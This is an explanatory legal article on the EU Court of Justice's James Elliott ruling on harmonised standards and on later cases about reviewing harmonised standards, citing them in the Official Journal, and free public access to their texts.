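# The James Elliott Ruling on Harmonised Standards and the Legitimacy of AI Standards

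## What did the Court decide in James Elliott, and why?

On 27 October 2016, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (Case C-613/14) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a recognised European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. The case was about crushed rock under a building in Dublin, but its reasoning is now part of the dispute over the standards that two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing for the EU's AI Act.

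### The New Approach

Different national requirements for products such as toys, lifts or gravel can split a common market by preventing manufacturers from selling in one country what they lawfully sell in another. The EU first tried to solve this with detailed legislation, product by product, an approach that Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* (2018), judges ineffective and inefficient. In May 1985 the Council, where national ministers sit, launched the New Approach. Under it, EU laws set only essential requirements, meaning general objectives such as safety, and standards supply the technical detail. The EU revised the system in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework, and in 2012 it adopted a separate regulation for the standards procedure, Regulation 1025/2012.

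The law behind the Dublin case was Directive 89/106 on construction products. Its essential requirements applied to finished works such as buildings, which had to satisfy them throughout an economically reasonable working life. A product was fit for the market if a properly designed building that contained it could meet them. These requirements were too general to test a load of stone against, so the Commission issued a standardisation request, then called a mandate. In Mandate M 125, of 6 July 1998, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on aggregates (crushed stone, sand and gravel), and the annexes specified the products and characteristics that the standards had to cover.

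CEN and CENELEC are private non-profit associations that bring together delegates of the national standards bodies. CENELEC handles electrical engineering. Their technical committees look for consensus between national positions and competing economic and social interests. CEN's committee on aggregates wrote the standard EN 13242:2002, which CEN approved on 23 September 2002. Ireland's standards authority issued it as I.S. EN 13242:2002. On 27 March 2003 the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. When the Commission cites a standard, it publishes only the reference. The national bodies sell the text under copyright.

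Medzmariashvili explains in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards* that a standard acquires its legal force only when it is cited. From then on, authorities must presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is known as the presumption of conformity. The manufacturer can put the CE marking on the product to show that it complies with EU rules, and Member States may not obstruct the product's sale or use. A manufacturer may still ignore the standard and prove compliance in some other way.

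### The building in Ballymun

In 2004 James Elliott Construction was building a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. The specification required the floors to be laid on 225 mm of compacted "Clause 804" hardcore, a hard-wearing crushed stone whose name comes from the Irish road specifications. Irish Asphalt supplied the stone from its own quarry for €25,000 plus VAT. After practical completion in 2005, hairline cracks appeared in the ground floor and walls, and they grew until the building was unusable.

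The stone contained framboidal pyrite, an unstable form of iron sulphide. When it gets wet, it produces sulphuric acid, which reacts with calcite in the rock to form gypsum. The gypsum takes up more room and pushes the floor upwards. The builder accepted responsibility for its work and carried out repairs in 2009 at a direct cost of €1.55 million, according to the Supreme Court of Ireland's *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt Ltd* (2014) (the EU judgment gives €1.5 million). It had already sought the money from the supplier.

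The trial in the Irish High Court lasted 56 days and dealt almost entirely with expert evidence on what had caused the damage. Irish Asphalt argued at one stage that the floors had not risen and that the building had sunk. In May 2011 the judge found for the builder. Tests showed that stone from under the building did not meet the Irish standard, in particular on sulphur. The supplier had therefore breached the contract, because Irish statute adds a term to sales by a business that the goods must be of "merchantable quality". This means roughly that they must be as fit for their usual purpose, and as durable, as a buyer can reasonably expect.

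On appeal, Irish Asphalt stopped contesting the chemistry and relied on EU law. The Irish standard was the national version of EN 13242. Under clause 6.3, a producer who must state an aggregate's total sulphur content must measure it by the method in another CEN standard, EN 1744-1:1998, and declare it in one of a set of categories. Under an annex, compliance with the clauses listed there creates a presumption that the aggregate is fit for its intended use.

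According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*, Irish Asphalt argued from this that once a European standard exists, every claim about the product, in contract, tort or under statute, depends only on whether the product passed the approved tests at the time of supply. A defect that appeared years later, in the buyer's hands, would be irrelevant. The company also argued that the High Court had read new requirements for inertness, durability and strength into the idea of merchantable quality. In its view, these were technical rules that Ireland should have notified to the Commission in draft under Directive 98/34, and courts must set aside unnotified technical rules even in a dispute between two companies.

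The Irish Supreme Court found nothing in either directive to suggest such a radical change to the law of liability, but it could not rule out that the arguments would affect the outcome. On 2 December 2014 it rejected the appeal on Irish law and left the EU law points open. It then asked the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling, which is that Court's answer to a national court's question about the meaning or validity of EU law. Before considering the sulphur tests, the Court of Justice had to decide whether it had the power to interpret a text that CEN had written.

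### Why the Court could interpret a private text

Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Court of Justice give preliminary rulings on the Treaties and on acts of the EU's "institutions, bodies, offices or agencies". CEN is none of these, so the Court relied on older case law (paragraph 34) under which it can also interpret acts of outside bodies if those acts are "by their nature measures implementing or applying an act of EU law".

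That case law came from international agreements. In *S. Z. Sevince v Staatssecretaris van Justitie* (1990), the Netherlands had refused a Turkish worker a residence permit. The worker relied on decisions of the Association Council, a joint body under the 1963 agreement between Turkey and the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. The Court held that it could interpret those decisions because they gave effect to the agreement, which was part of Community law. It added that Article 267 (then Article 177) exists so that the same rule means the same thing in every Member State.

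The Court went further in *Deutsche Shell AG v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Harburg* (1993). German customs had ordered the oil company to seal its river vessels, following "arrangements" that a joint committee had adopted under a transit convention with neighbouring countries. Although the arrangements were only a recommendation, the Court held that they were part of Community law, that it could interpret them, and that national courts had to take them into consideration when deciding cases. In *James Elliott*, the Court cited this judgment as authority that it can interpret measures that are not binding (paragraph 35).

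The precedents are only loosely comparable, because each concerned a committee set up under a treaty the Community had signed, whereas CEN is a private association that would exist without any EU directive. Volpato (2017) points out in *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* that this line of cases developed in the field of external relations. The Court therefore still had to show that a CEN standard has a comparably close tie to EU legislation, which it tries to do in paragraphs 36 to 46.

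The Court of Justice concluded in paragraph 40 that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". It relied on the standard's effects. The standard gives the essential requirements concrete technical form, citation attaches the presumption of conformity, and the presumption and the CE marking together open the whole EU market to the product. The Court also reasoned that one has to read the standard to find out whether the directive's presumption applies to a given load of stone. A court that could interpret the directive but not the standard would be unable to say when one of the directive's own rules applied.

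The Court then turned to the Commission's control over the standard (paragraphs 43 to 45). It acknowledged that a private organisation drafts the standard, but said that the standard is a necessary measure for implementing the directive, that the essential requirements strictly govern it, and that the work is "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission". It relied on Mandate M 125 as evidence. CEN could accept the mandate only after the Commission had endorsed its work programme, and any proposal to cover additional products or characteristics had to be submitted to the Commission for analysis. CEN also had to send annual progress reports with the latest drafts attached, and to submit the final drafts so that the Commission could confirm that they complied with the mandate before citing them. These powers are real, but they mostly concern scope and procedure, and the same mandate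 left CEN's committees to provide the technical answer.

The last element was enforcement by the Commission, which sues Member States that prevent harmonised standards from taking full effect (paragraph 46). The Court cited a recent example, *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2014), Case C-100/13, in which it had ruled against Germany's *Bauregellisten*. These official lists of construction rules made certain products meet extra national standards although they already carried the CE marking. Because a harmonised standard can put a national government in breach of its obligations, it is hard to describe as a private document. *ECJ judgement on C-100/13*, in the trade journal BFT International, reported that the judgment covered three groups of products. Germany suspended the provisions that the Court had named, according to the testing laboratory eco-institut.

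This also explains how the Court of Justice dealt with the objection that harmonised standards are voluntary, which the directive's own preamble supports by describing them as non-mandatory texts. In paragraph 42 the Court agreed that a manufacturer may prove compliance by other means, but held that this does not call the standard's legal effects into question. Once a manufacturer chooses to follow the standard, the consequences bind the authorities of every Member State, which may not demand anything more of the product. Klinger and Senden, in *How Failing Aggregates Brought About a Landmark Decision of the CJEU*, treat these legal effects as one of the two main pillars of the ruling. Volpato considers that the Court did not strictly need to establish them, since *Deutsche Shell* already allowed it to interpret measures with no binding effect.

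Paragraph 42 did not persuade the European Parliament, which passed a resolution the following year calling standards voluntary, market-driven tools that "cannot be seen as EU law". The European Law Blog's *Pandoras Box* (2017) found this passage remarkable after *James Elliott*.

### The Advocate General's route

An Advocate General is a member of the Court who advises the judges in a public, non-binding opinion before they decide. Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered his opinion in James Elliott on 28 January 2016. He reached the same conclusion on jurisdiction as the Court later did, but with a bolder argument. He argued that the Court should regard harmonised standards as acts of the EU's institutions, bodies, offices or agencies, which would bring them directly within the wording of Article 267.

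He gave three reasons, which Volpato sets out. First, the Court could have interpreted the technical detail if the EU had written it all into the directive, and the legislature's choice of a different drafting technique should not reduce the Court's jurisdiction. Second, the Commission controls the process through its mandate beforehand and its review before citation afterwards, and Regulation 1025/2012 allows formal objections to a standard. He called the arrangement a case of "controlled" legislative delegation to a private body. Third, CEN depends legally and financially on the EU when it does this work. Here he drew on *Fra.bo*, a 2012 judgment about a German private body that had refused to certify an Italian firm's copper fittings. The Court had applied the EU's free-movement rules to that body because German law treated the products it certified as compliant. He reasoned that if a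 reference in national law can bring a private standards body under EU law, a reference in an EU directive must do so all the more.

The judges used much of this material but did not adopt his classification, and they never used the word delegation. Cuccuru describes the outcome as taking the standards into the EU legal order while keeping the standards bodies at the edge of its institutions. Volpato infers from the Court's reasoning that a harmonised standard remains the act of a private organisation, and that the Commission's supervision is not enough to make the Commission its author. That bears on whether anyone can ask a court to annul a standard, and on whether EU law permits the transfer of such powers at all. The Court did not address either question, though the Advocate General's wording would have made both unavoidable.

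### The contract dispute

The rest of the judgment mattered more to the two companies. The Irish court had asked whether a buyer can prove a breach of EN 13242 only with the standard's prescribed sulphur test, carried out at the time of production or supply, or can also rely on later tests. The builder's case depended on the answer because its evidence came from stone that had already been laid under a finished floor.

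The Court of Justice held that the standard does not bind a national court on either point (paragraphs 48 to 53). Directive 89/106 aimed to remove obstacles to trade, so it harmonised the conditions for placing construction products on the market. Neither the directive nor clause 6.3 harmonised the rules of evidence in a dispute over a sales contract, so Irish law still governed how and when a buyer could prove that the goods fell short of the contract.

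The Advocate General had also favoured the builder on this point, for a slightly different reason. According to the law firm William Fry's summary, *Advocate General Opinion on Pyrite Case*, he read EN 13242 itself as allowing other test methods at any time in the product's economically reasonable working life, whereas the judges thought the standard had no bearing on the question.

The Court treated the presumption in the same way (paragraphs 54 to 61). Irish Asphalt wanted aggregate that conformed to the standard to count as merchantable under the Irish statute. The Court replied that the presumption of fitness for use serves only to let a product circulate freely within the EU. It does not help to decide whether a seller has kept a contractual promise, and an Irish court need not apply it when judging merchantable quality. A product can therefore be lawful to sell anywhere in the EU even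 though supplying it breaches a particular contract.

The Court also rejected the notification argument (paragraphs 63 to 72). The statutory terms on quality apply to sales of all kinds of goods unless the parties agree otherwise. They do not lay down the characteristics of any particular product or prohibit its sale, so they are not "technical regulations" and Ireland had no duty to notify them. Irish Asphalt had now lost every point of EU law for which the Supreme Court had postponed its final decision.

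The Court arguably separated technical standards from legal rules too neatly. Cuccuru considers a rigid division between them excessively formalistic, given how standards work in practice. The Ballymun dispute supports this view to some extent, because the High Court itself treated the stone's failure to meet the standard as a reason for finding it unmerchantable. The judgment does not forbid that reasoning, since a national court may give a harmonised standard whatever weight its own contract law allows. The Court held only that EU law does not make the presumption decisive.

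### The scope of the holding

The operative part, the judgment's formal ruling, is narrower than the phrase "part of EU law" suggests. The Court held that it has jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised standard within the meaning of Directive 89/106 once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. A standard that CEN writes on its own initiative falls outside those terms. EN 1744-1, which contains the sulphur test, also appears to fall outside them because CEN adopted it without a mandate. The Court mentioned the lack of a mandate but did not rule on the document's status.

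The judgment does not make harmonised standards compulsory for manufacturers. The Irish Supreme Court had asked only about interpretation, so the Court did not consider whether a harmonised standard can be invalid. It also did not say whether the public must be able to read one free of charge. The Irish court had asked whether EN 13242 sets a limit on sulphur, and the Advocate General thought that it contained no 1% ceiling, but the Court left the question open because its answers on the contract made it unnecessary. EN 13242 was the first harmonised standard to come before the Court for interpretation, and the Court held only that it does not govern how or when a national judge establishes a breach of contract.

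The Court's reasoning may extend beyond construction products, but this is less certain than later citations tend to suggest. Volpato notes that Directive 89/106 was unusual. As two Advocates General had observed in earlier cases, its standards, unlike those under most New Approach directives, were to become binding on Member States after a transition period. The Court did not rely on that feature, though one could argue that it is why these standards count as EU law. Volpato thinks there is probably no reason to confine the ruling to this field. The main steps of the reasoning, from the Commission's request to the presumption of conformity, recur wherever the EU uses the New Approach. An early follow-up case also concerned construction products. In *Anstar* (Case C-630/16), decided in December 2017, the Court ruled on whether another CEN standard, EN 1090-1, covers anchors set into wet concrete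 to hold up façades.

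## Can a court review or annul a harmonised standard?

An EU court probably cannot annul the text of a harmonised standard, because a private body wrote it. It can annul the Commission's decision to cite the standard in the Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect. But few people have the right to ask for this, and the judges would review the technical content only lightly.

*James Elliott* dealt only with interpretation. In a validity review, a court decides whether a measure is lawful. A challenger might argue, for example, that a standard for gravel allows so much sulphur that buildings cannot meet the directive's essential requirements, or that CEN's committee went beyond the Commission's mandate. A court that can only interpret the standard has to take its content as given.

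### The text of the standard

The Treaty offers two main ways to contest an EU measure. A national court can ask the Court of Justice whether the measure is valid (Article 267), or a claimant can bring an action for annulment directly before the EU courts (Article 263). Both provisions cover acts of the EU's institutions and bodies, and in *James Elliott* the Court accepted that CEN is not one of them.

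Volpato concludes that this arguably rules out a direct action against the standard itself. The precedents the Court borrowed concern decisions of treaty committees, and they widen its powers only under Article 267. Before 2016, lawyers usually gave a different reason for the immunity of standards: a voluntary text has no binding effects to annul. The Court weakened that argument by stressing the effects of the presumption of conformity, but it created a new obstacle to annulment by treating the author of a standard as a private body. As Dingemann and Kottmann (2020) point out in *Legal Opinion On the European System of Harmonised Standards*, written for the German economy ministry, the Court again described CEN as an organisation under private law and not an EU body in *SAKSA* (2018), which concerned a diesel fuel standard.

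By the same reasoning, a national court probably could not obtain a ruling from the Court of Justice on whether the text is valid, though the Court did not decide this in *James Elliott*.

### The decision to cite

For a long time, citing a standard in the Official Journal did not look like a decision either. A 1998 Commission report, quoted in *European Judiciary and Harmonised Standards* (Cuccuru, 2018), stated that "no positive decision is required by which authorities approve the standards". On this view, citation merely informed readers that a standard existed. The legal scholar Harm Schepel argued in 2013 that Regulation 1025/2012 had changed this. Under Article 10, the Commission may cite a standard only if it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, so each citation implies that the Commission has checked the standard and takes responsibility for it.

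The General Court, which hears most direct actions at first instance, took the same approach in *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), also known as *Global Garden Products*. An inspection for Latvia's consumer authority had measured 87 mm between an electric lawn mower's blade and the rear wall of the blade's housing. The 2010 version of the relevant CENELEC standard required at least 120 mm, whereas the 2006 version, which the manufacturer had followed, set no exact minimum. The Commission sided with Latvia. It considered that the 2006 version had lost the presumption of conformity in December 2009, when a new machinery directive replaced the one under which the Commission had cited that version.

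The General Court disagreed. It reasoned that citation gives a standard its legal force, so decisions on citation are "legal acts against which an action for annulment may be brought" (paragraph 60). These decisions are also acts of general application, which normally stay in force until the competent authority openly repeals them. Because the Commission had not done so, the manufacturer could rely on the 2006 version until the end of August 2013, just before CENELEC's own withdrawal date.

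The remark about annulment was only a step in this argument, since the manufacturer was challenging the Commission's decision on the mower, not a citation. Cuccuru nonetheless treats the point as settled, and Dingemann and Kottmann extend it to final refusals to cite. If a court annulled a citation, the standard itself would remain. National bodies could still sell it and manufacturers could still use it, but complying with it would no longer create a binding presumption of conformity.

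### Who can sue

Governments and the main EU institutions can bring an action for annulment without showing that a measure affects them, but everyone else needs standing. Before the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, a company or association that was not the addressee of a measure had to be "directly and individually concerned" by it. The courts read this test so strictly that few claimants passed. Article 263 now drops the requirement of individual concern for "regulatory acts" that entail no implementing measures. A regulatory act is any act of general application other than legislation. Cuccuru thinks that a citation fits this description and takes effect without any further measure.

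The claimant must still show direct concern, which means that the act changes the claimant's legal position by itself and leaves no discretion to whoever applies it. Schepel expected the new rule to open the courts to outvoted national standards bodies, interest groups and manufacturers. Cuccuru found an obstacle for each possible claimant.

A manufacturer has the most plausible case. A new standard may suit a competitor's design and force the firm to alter its own, and the firm could argue that the Commission restricted the free movement of goods by citing the standard. But it would have to prove that the presumption of conformity caused the harm, since the market might have adopted the standard anyway because it was good or because most producers already worked that way. The judges would then have to decide whether another technical solution would have restricted trade less, and whether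 the Commission should have known about it.

An outvoted national standards body has a weaker claim, because CEN's internal rules require it to adopt the standard nationally with or without the citation. CEN and CENELEC have an appeal procedure for such disputes.

Regulation 1025/2012 also recognises four European organisations that represent consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small businesses. They take part in standardisation without a vote. In a 2017 article cited by Cuccuru, Colombo and Eliantonio argue that these organisations lack standing because the Regulation only tells the standards bodies to encourage their participation and gives the organisations few enforceable rights. Cuccuru thinks they might have a claim if a standards body ignored the rights they do have, but he doubts that they would sue the Commission, which pays for much of their work.

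When the Commission refuses to cite a standard, CEN and CENELEC lose out because a standard without the presumption of conformity is harder to sell. They have no right to a citation, but they could complain that the Commission gave no proper reasons, or bring an action for failure to act (Article 265) if it did not decide on a finished standard within a reasonable time. Cuccuru expects them to settle such matters in their regular dialogue with the Commission.

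He also describes the action for annulment as the only way to obtain even an indirect judgment on a standard's merits. That seems too strong, because a citation is the Commission's own act, and a national court should be able to ask the Court of Justice whether it is valid. This could matter to someone injured by a compliant product years later, since an action for annulment must normally begin within two months. Parties who clearly could have brought that action in time but did not cannot use the national route, but few private parties clearly could have brought it.

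### Formal objections

A Member State or the European Parliament can also object, under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, that a standard does not fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission consults a committee of national representatives and then decides whether to cite the standard, refuse it, withdraw an existing citation, or attach a restriction. In December 2014, for instance, the Netherlands objected to a standard for whirlpool baths, arguing that it took too little account of the rules for electrical installations, so that a bath could comply with the standard and still fail the law's safety objectives. Companies, consumers and campaign groups cannot lodge an objection themselves and have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

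Cuccuru counted six decided objections between the Regulation's entry into force and November 2017. Dingemann and Kottmann argue that a Member State can directly challenge a decision to cite a standard, a final refusal, or a failure to decide. Their argument is better than Cuccuru's, which is that a Member State must use the objection procedure first and can go to court only against its outcome. Cuccuru relies mainly on *Cremonini*, a 1980 judgment on an older safeguard procedure. But that case arose from a criminal prosecution in Italy and did not concern a government's action for annulment, and a regulation cannot take away a right to sue that the Treaty grants.

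Germany has tested the procedure furthest. After losing the *Bauregellisten* case, it objected in 2015 to six standards under the parallel procedure in the construction products regulation (Regulation 305/2011), arguing that gaps in them put buildings, health and the environment at risk. The Commission dismissed two of the objections, according to *Construction products*, a notice from Germany's environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium). They concerned wood flooring and surfaces for sports areas. In January 2017 the Commission kept both standards in the Official Journal with a restriction, and Germany asked the General Court to annul the two decisions, according to Dziennik Urzędowy Unii Europejskiej (2017), the Polish edition of the Official Journal.

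The General Court dismissed the action, *Germany v Commission* (Case T-229/17), on 10 April 2019. The official notice, *Wyrok Sądu z dnia 10 kwietnia 2019 r. — Niemcy/Komisja* (2019), lists the duty to give reasons among the subjects of the judgment. The building trade's main concern was whether national rules could fill the gaps in the European standards in the meantime. In *Lücken in europäischen Bauproduktnormen bleiben ungeschlossen* (2019), the construction industry's federation, the Hauptverband der Deutschen Bauindustrie, regretted that the judges had missed the chance to allow this.

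Germany lost again before the Court of Justice on 17 December 2020 (Cases C-475/19 P and C-688/19 P). A parliamentary paper from the Deutscher Bundestag (2021) reports that the Court's reasoning partly concerned products that a harmonised standard does not cover or covers only in part. For these products, the construction rules let a manufacturer apply for an individual European assessment. The outcome offers little encouragement to other challengers, since Germany lost even though it had specialist lawyers and did not have to prove standing.

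### How closely the judges would look

Even if a claimant reaches the court, the test is lenient towards the Commission. In technically complex matters the EU courts usually check whether the Commission followed the procedure, gave reasons and got the facts right, and whether it made a "manifest error of assessment" or misused its powers. They do not substitute their own technical judgment for the Commission's. Cuccuru draws this from competition law and sees no reason why judges should go further with standards, which they lack the expertise to assess. A standard might fail this test if it omits something the law plainly requires, but almost certainly not because it sets a limit at a debatable level.

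A court can achieve some of the effects of review by interpreting a harmonised standard, as *Anstar* shows. Finland's safety authority had forbidden the manufacturer Anstar to put the CE marking on four categories of steel parts under the standard EN 1090-1, because it thought that the standard and its mandate did not cover them. In its judgment of 14 December 2017, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard must be read in the light of its mandate and cannot have a wider scope (paragraphs 35 and 36). It also held that guidelines from standards bodies on the scope of a standard do not bind national courts. The Court then set its own criterion, under which the standard covers parts with a structural function, meaning parts whose removal would immediately cause the structure to lose resistance.

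When a standard's wording is open to interpretation, the Court can thus keep it within the limits of the Commission's request without declaring any of it invalid. This does not help when the complaint is that a clearly worded standard has bad content.

### Delegation

If a harmonised standard is part of EU law, someone must have had the power to make it. EU law restricts the transfer of such power to outside bodies. In the leading case, *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steel company contested payments under a scrap metal scheme. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had left private-law bodies to run the scheme. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not wide discretion. In *Short Selling* (2014), it applied a somewhat more flexible version of this rule to the EU's securities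 markets agency. It upheld the agency's power to restrict certain trades because legislation set conditions and criteria for its use and courts could review the agency's decisions.

Critics of the New Approach have long argued that it fails this test because essential requirements are often vague, which leaves the committees that turn them into numbers to make real choices without adequate control. Volpato therefore thinks that the Advocate General's phrase "controlled" delegation could have opened a Pandora's box. The judges avoided the word "delegation", but she finds hints in their reasoning that they consider the system lawful. They described standards as strictly governed by the essential requirements, which resembles the conditions and criteria in *Short Selling*, and they reduced the immunity of standards from the courts by accepting jurisdiction to interpret them.

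The second hint is weaker than the first. *Short Selling* called for review of a measure against the aims the legislator had set, and a power to interpret does not allow such review. An action against the citation does, though the rules on standing and the manifest error test limit it.

Dingemann and Kottmann deny that any delegation took place. The Commission deals with the standards bodies through contracts and jointly agreed guidelines, and those bodies may turn down a request, as they did on 16 June 2020 with one for standards on medical devices. The opinion adds that if standards were EU legislation in the full sense, they would need a statement of reasons and translation into every official language. They would also override conflicting national law, although the Court in *James Elliott* had let Irish contract law demand more than the standard did. Germany's constitutional court might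 even refuse to apply them, since it has expressed concern about transfers of legislative power to bodies that the EU treaties do not provide for. The opinion concludes that standards are "part of EU law" only for the purposes of the Court's jurisdiction under Article 267. Germany's Federal Administrative Court had also read the judgment narrowly in September 2018.

The opinion's conclusion rests heavily on how awkward the alternative would be, and a later judgment has weakened it. In March 2024 the Court relied on the same status in a dispute about public access to standards, which did not involve a preliminary ruling. *Is it really all about the money* observes that the judgment placed the Commission at the centre of European standardisation. M. Kottmann, who co-wrote the opinion, also appears among Germany's lawyers in the case about flooring and sports surfaces.

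The more convincing way to avoid the *Meroni* problem is to treat the citation as the real legal act. Medzmariashvili's account of citation and the lawn mower judgment both point in this direction, and Tretow (2026) holds that standards acquire their practical force in the single market only through publication in the Official Journal. On this view, CEN prepares a technical proposal, the Commission decides whether to give it legal effect, and the EU's institutions keep all the decision-making power. But the argument depends on how well the Commission examines the text. If officials cite standards they cannot assess, the committee that drafted them is in practice making the decision.

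### The Commission's new procedure

The standards bodies and the European Parliament drew different conclusions from *James Elliott*. In early 2017 CEN and CENELEC circulated an informal position paper (a "non-paper"). According to Dingemann and Kottmann's summary, the two bodies stressed that the Court had decided only on its own jurisdiction and had confirmed that standards are not binding and that the standards bodies are private. Parliament's 2017 resolution rested on the concern that the legislator should determine how far the law protects consumers, health, safety, the environment and data.

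The Commission took the judgment as an instruction to supervise more closely. In a communication of November 2018, it wrote that the Court had reiterated its responsibility for initiating, managing and monitoring work on harmonised standards. It concluded that it had to follow the drafting thoroughly and assess whether each standard complies with the law, including whether the process had been inclusive. It had already replaced its former advisers with a system of Harmonised Standards (HAS) consultants in mid-2018. Its standardisation requests became much more detailed and acquired an expiry date. It also stopped announcing citations as notices in the C series of the Official Journal, which is for information, and began adopting them as implementing decisions in the L series, which is for legislation, making it harder to deny that a citation is a legal act.

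Industry and the standards bodies complained that all this slowed citation down. The Commission consulted interested parties between July and September 2019. Most of them criticised the new consultants and formats as cumbersome and based on a misreading of the Court, and found citation too slow and too restrictive. In January 2020 CEN and CENELEC compiled a list of standards that the Commission had still not cited even though its own consultants had approved them. Bitkom (2024), the German digital industry association, also traces the stricter procedure to *James Elliott*.

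Dingemann and Kottmann argue that the Commission went further than Regulation 1025/2012 allows. They accept that the Commission must compare a standard with the request and with the legislation, but in their view this check concerns mainly form, completeness and consistency. The Commission may neither redo the committee's technical work nor examine in full how inclusive the drafting was. They add that wider checks could expose the EU to more claims for damages. The EU is not liable for errors in a standard as such, but it can be liable for how the Commission examines and cites one. Even then, claimants would rarely be able to prove a sufficiently serious breach and a causal link.

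This reading keeps the New Approach from becoming detailed regulation in practice, but it also weakens the best answer to *Meroni*, since a mainly formal check leaves the important choices with the committees. The new checks also cannot have caused the whole delay. By October 2017 the backlog of standards waiting for citation was so large that the Commission adopted an action plan to reduce it, and the new consultants did not start work until 2018.

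## Must harmonised standards be free to read?

Few outsiders can get a court to annul a harmonised standard's citation, but many have reason to read the standard. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that the public interest in reading harmonised standards outweighs the commercial interests of the bodies that sell them, so the Commission must release them free of charge on request. The Court has not decided whether copyright protects these texts, and the owners of international standards are contesting the release of theirs.

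The national members of CEN and CENELEC sell standards to finance part of their work. Employers usually cover the costs of the experts on the committees, so the sales pay mainly for secretariats, editing, translation and upkeep. But charging for standards can conflict with the rule of law, one of the EU's founding values under Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, because people cannot follow a rule, or check whether others follow it, if they cannot read it. This conflict hardly arose while lawyers regarded standards as voluntary private documents. Once the Court had held in *James Elliott* that a cited standard forms part of EU law, it was difficult to explain why a reader should have to buy it.

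### Four standards for toys and nickel

On 25 September 2018 Public.Resource.Org, a Californian non-profit that puts laws and technical standards online, and Right to Know, an Irish non-profit, asked the Commission for copies of four CEN standards. Three covered the safety of toys, including chemistry sets. The fourth described how to simulate wear on coated objects before testing them for the release of nickel, a common allergen.

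The applicants relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public access to documents that the EU institutions hold. The Commission refused them access and confirmed its refusal in January 2019. Article 4(2) requires an institution to withhold a document if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure".

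On 14 July 2021, the General Court upheld the Commission's refusal to release the standards (Case T-185/19). It accepted that the Commission could treat them as copyright works and that free copies would hurt sales. The applicants argued from *James Elliott* that a text that is part of EU law must be public. The General Court correctly replied that the Court of Justice had not found anything wrong with a system in which the Official Journal publishes only the reference and readers pay for the text, but nobody had raised that issue in *James Elliott*.

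On appeal, Advocate General Laila Medina proposed in June 2023 that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection because they are part of the law. IPKat's *Harmonized technical standards under EU copyright* (2024) explains that EU copyright can cover technical works such as computer programs and technical drawings, but the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets each country decide whether to protect legal texts. Medina pointed out that every Member State except Ireland excludes laws and official texts from protection.

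The comparison supports her argument less than it seems to, because German law, one of IPKat's examples, has a special rule that lets private standards keep their copyright when a law refers to them without reproducing their wording. EU product laws refer to harmonised standards in much the same way.

The Grand Chamber, the fifteen-judge formation that hears the Court's most important cases, ruled for the applicants on 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (Case C-588/21 P). It annulled the Commission's refusal on a narrower ground than Medina's. It considered the public interest first and found it overriding, so it did not need to decide on copyright.

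*James Elliott* established the first step of this reasoning, that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. The principle of free access to the law therefore applies to it. Without that ruling, the applicants would have had little more than a general argument for transparency, which the General Court had already rejected.

The Court reasoned that anyone contesting the presumption of conformity must show that the product falls short of the standard or that the standard itself is deficient, which requires reading it. The case for access to the nickel standard was stronger still, because EU chemicals law makes its use compulsory. The Court also held that free access must allow the people a law protects to check whether others comply with it. The right therefore extends to the parents of a child with a chemistry set as well as to the set's manufacturer.

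### What the Court left open on copyright

On the day of the judgment, CEN and CENELEC (2024) said that it "does not call into question" copyright in harmonised standards, and welcomed the Court's decision not to follow Advocate General Medina. The German standards bodies DIN and DKE took the same view in DIN's *The ruling of the European Court of Justice strengthens the proven division* (2024), and added that the right of access is a right against the Commission. Both statements are accurate, but the Court did not confirm that copyright protects the standards, and a future litigant could still make Medina's argument.

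The difference matters most to Public.Resource.Org. According to Euronews (2024), CEN and CENELEC pointed out that access to a document does not override any copyright limits on reproducing it. Someone who obtains a standard from the Commission can read it but may infringe copyright by posting it online. The applicants' lawyers nevertheless told the press that the outcome "will require a full reset of the European Standardisation System".

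### The cigarette cases

A second line of cases concerns standards that an EU law names and makes compulsory. The Tobacco Products Directive (2014/40) caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body. The EU has never published the text of those methods in its Official Journal.

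In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation (Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd) asked the Dutch product safety authority to make sure that filter cigarettes met the limits. It objected to the ISO method because the testing machine leaves the ventilation holes in the filter open, so that air dilutes the smoke, whereas a smoker's lips and fingers cover some of the holes. The authority refused, and the Rotterdam District Court referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice.

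In its first ruling, on 22 February 2022 (Case C-160/20), the Court of Justice held that the EU legislature may refer to ISO standards without publishing them, but that such standards can bind the general public only after publication in the Official Journal. The standards did bind tobacco companies, because they could get the official text through the national standards bodies. The Rotterdam court concluded that nobody could enforce the ISO method against the foundation, and that the method was inconsistent with the directive because it ignored the covered holes.

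The authority, the responsible minister and the tobacco industry appealed, and the Dutch appeal court asked whether this result still holds when the foundation has in fact read the standards. Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou advised in September 2025 that the directive did not allow associations like the foundation to demand another method at all. According to Génération Sans Tabac's *The CJEU questioned on the validity of cigarette emission measurements*, he read the 2022 ruling as allowing only certain companies to do so. TabakNee's *Advocate General of the EU Court* (2025) noted that he still wanted to discuss whether the unpublished standards were valid.

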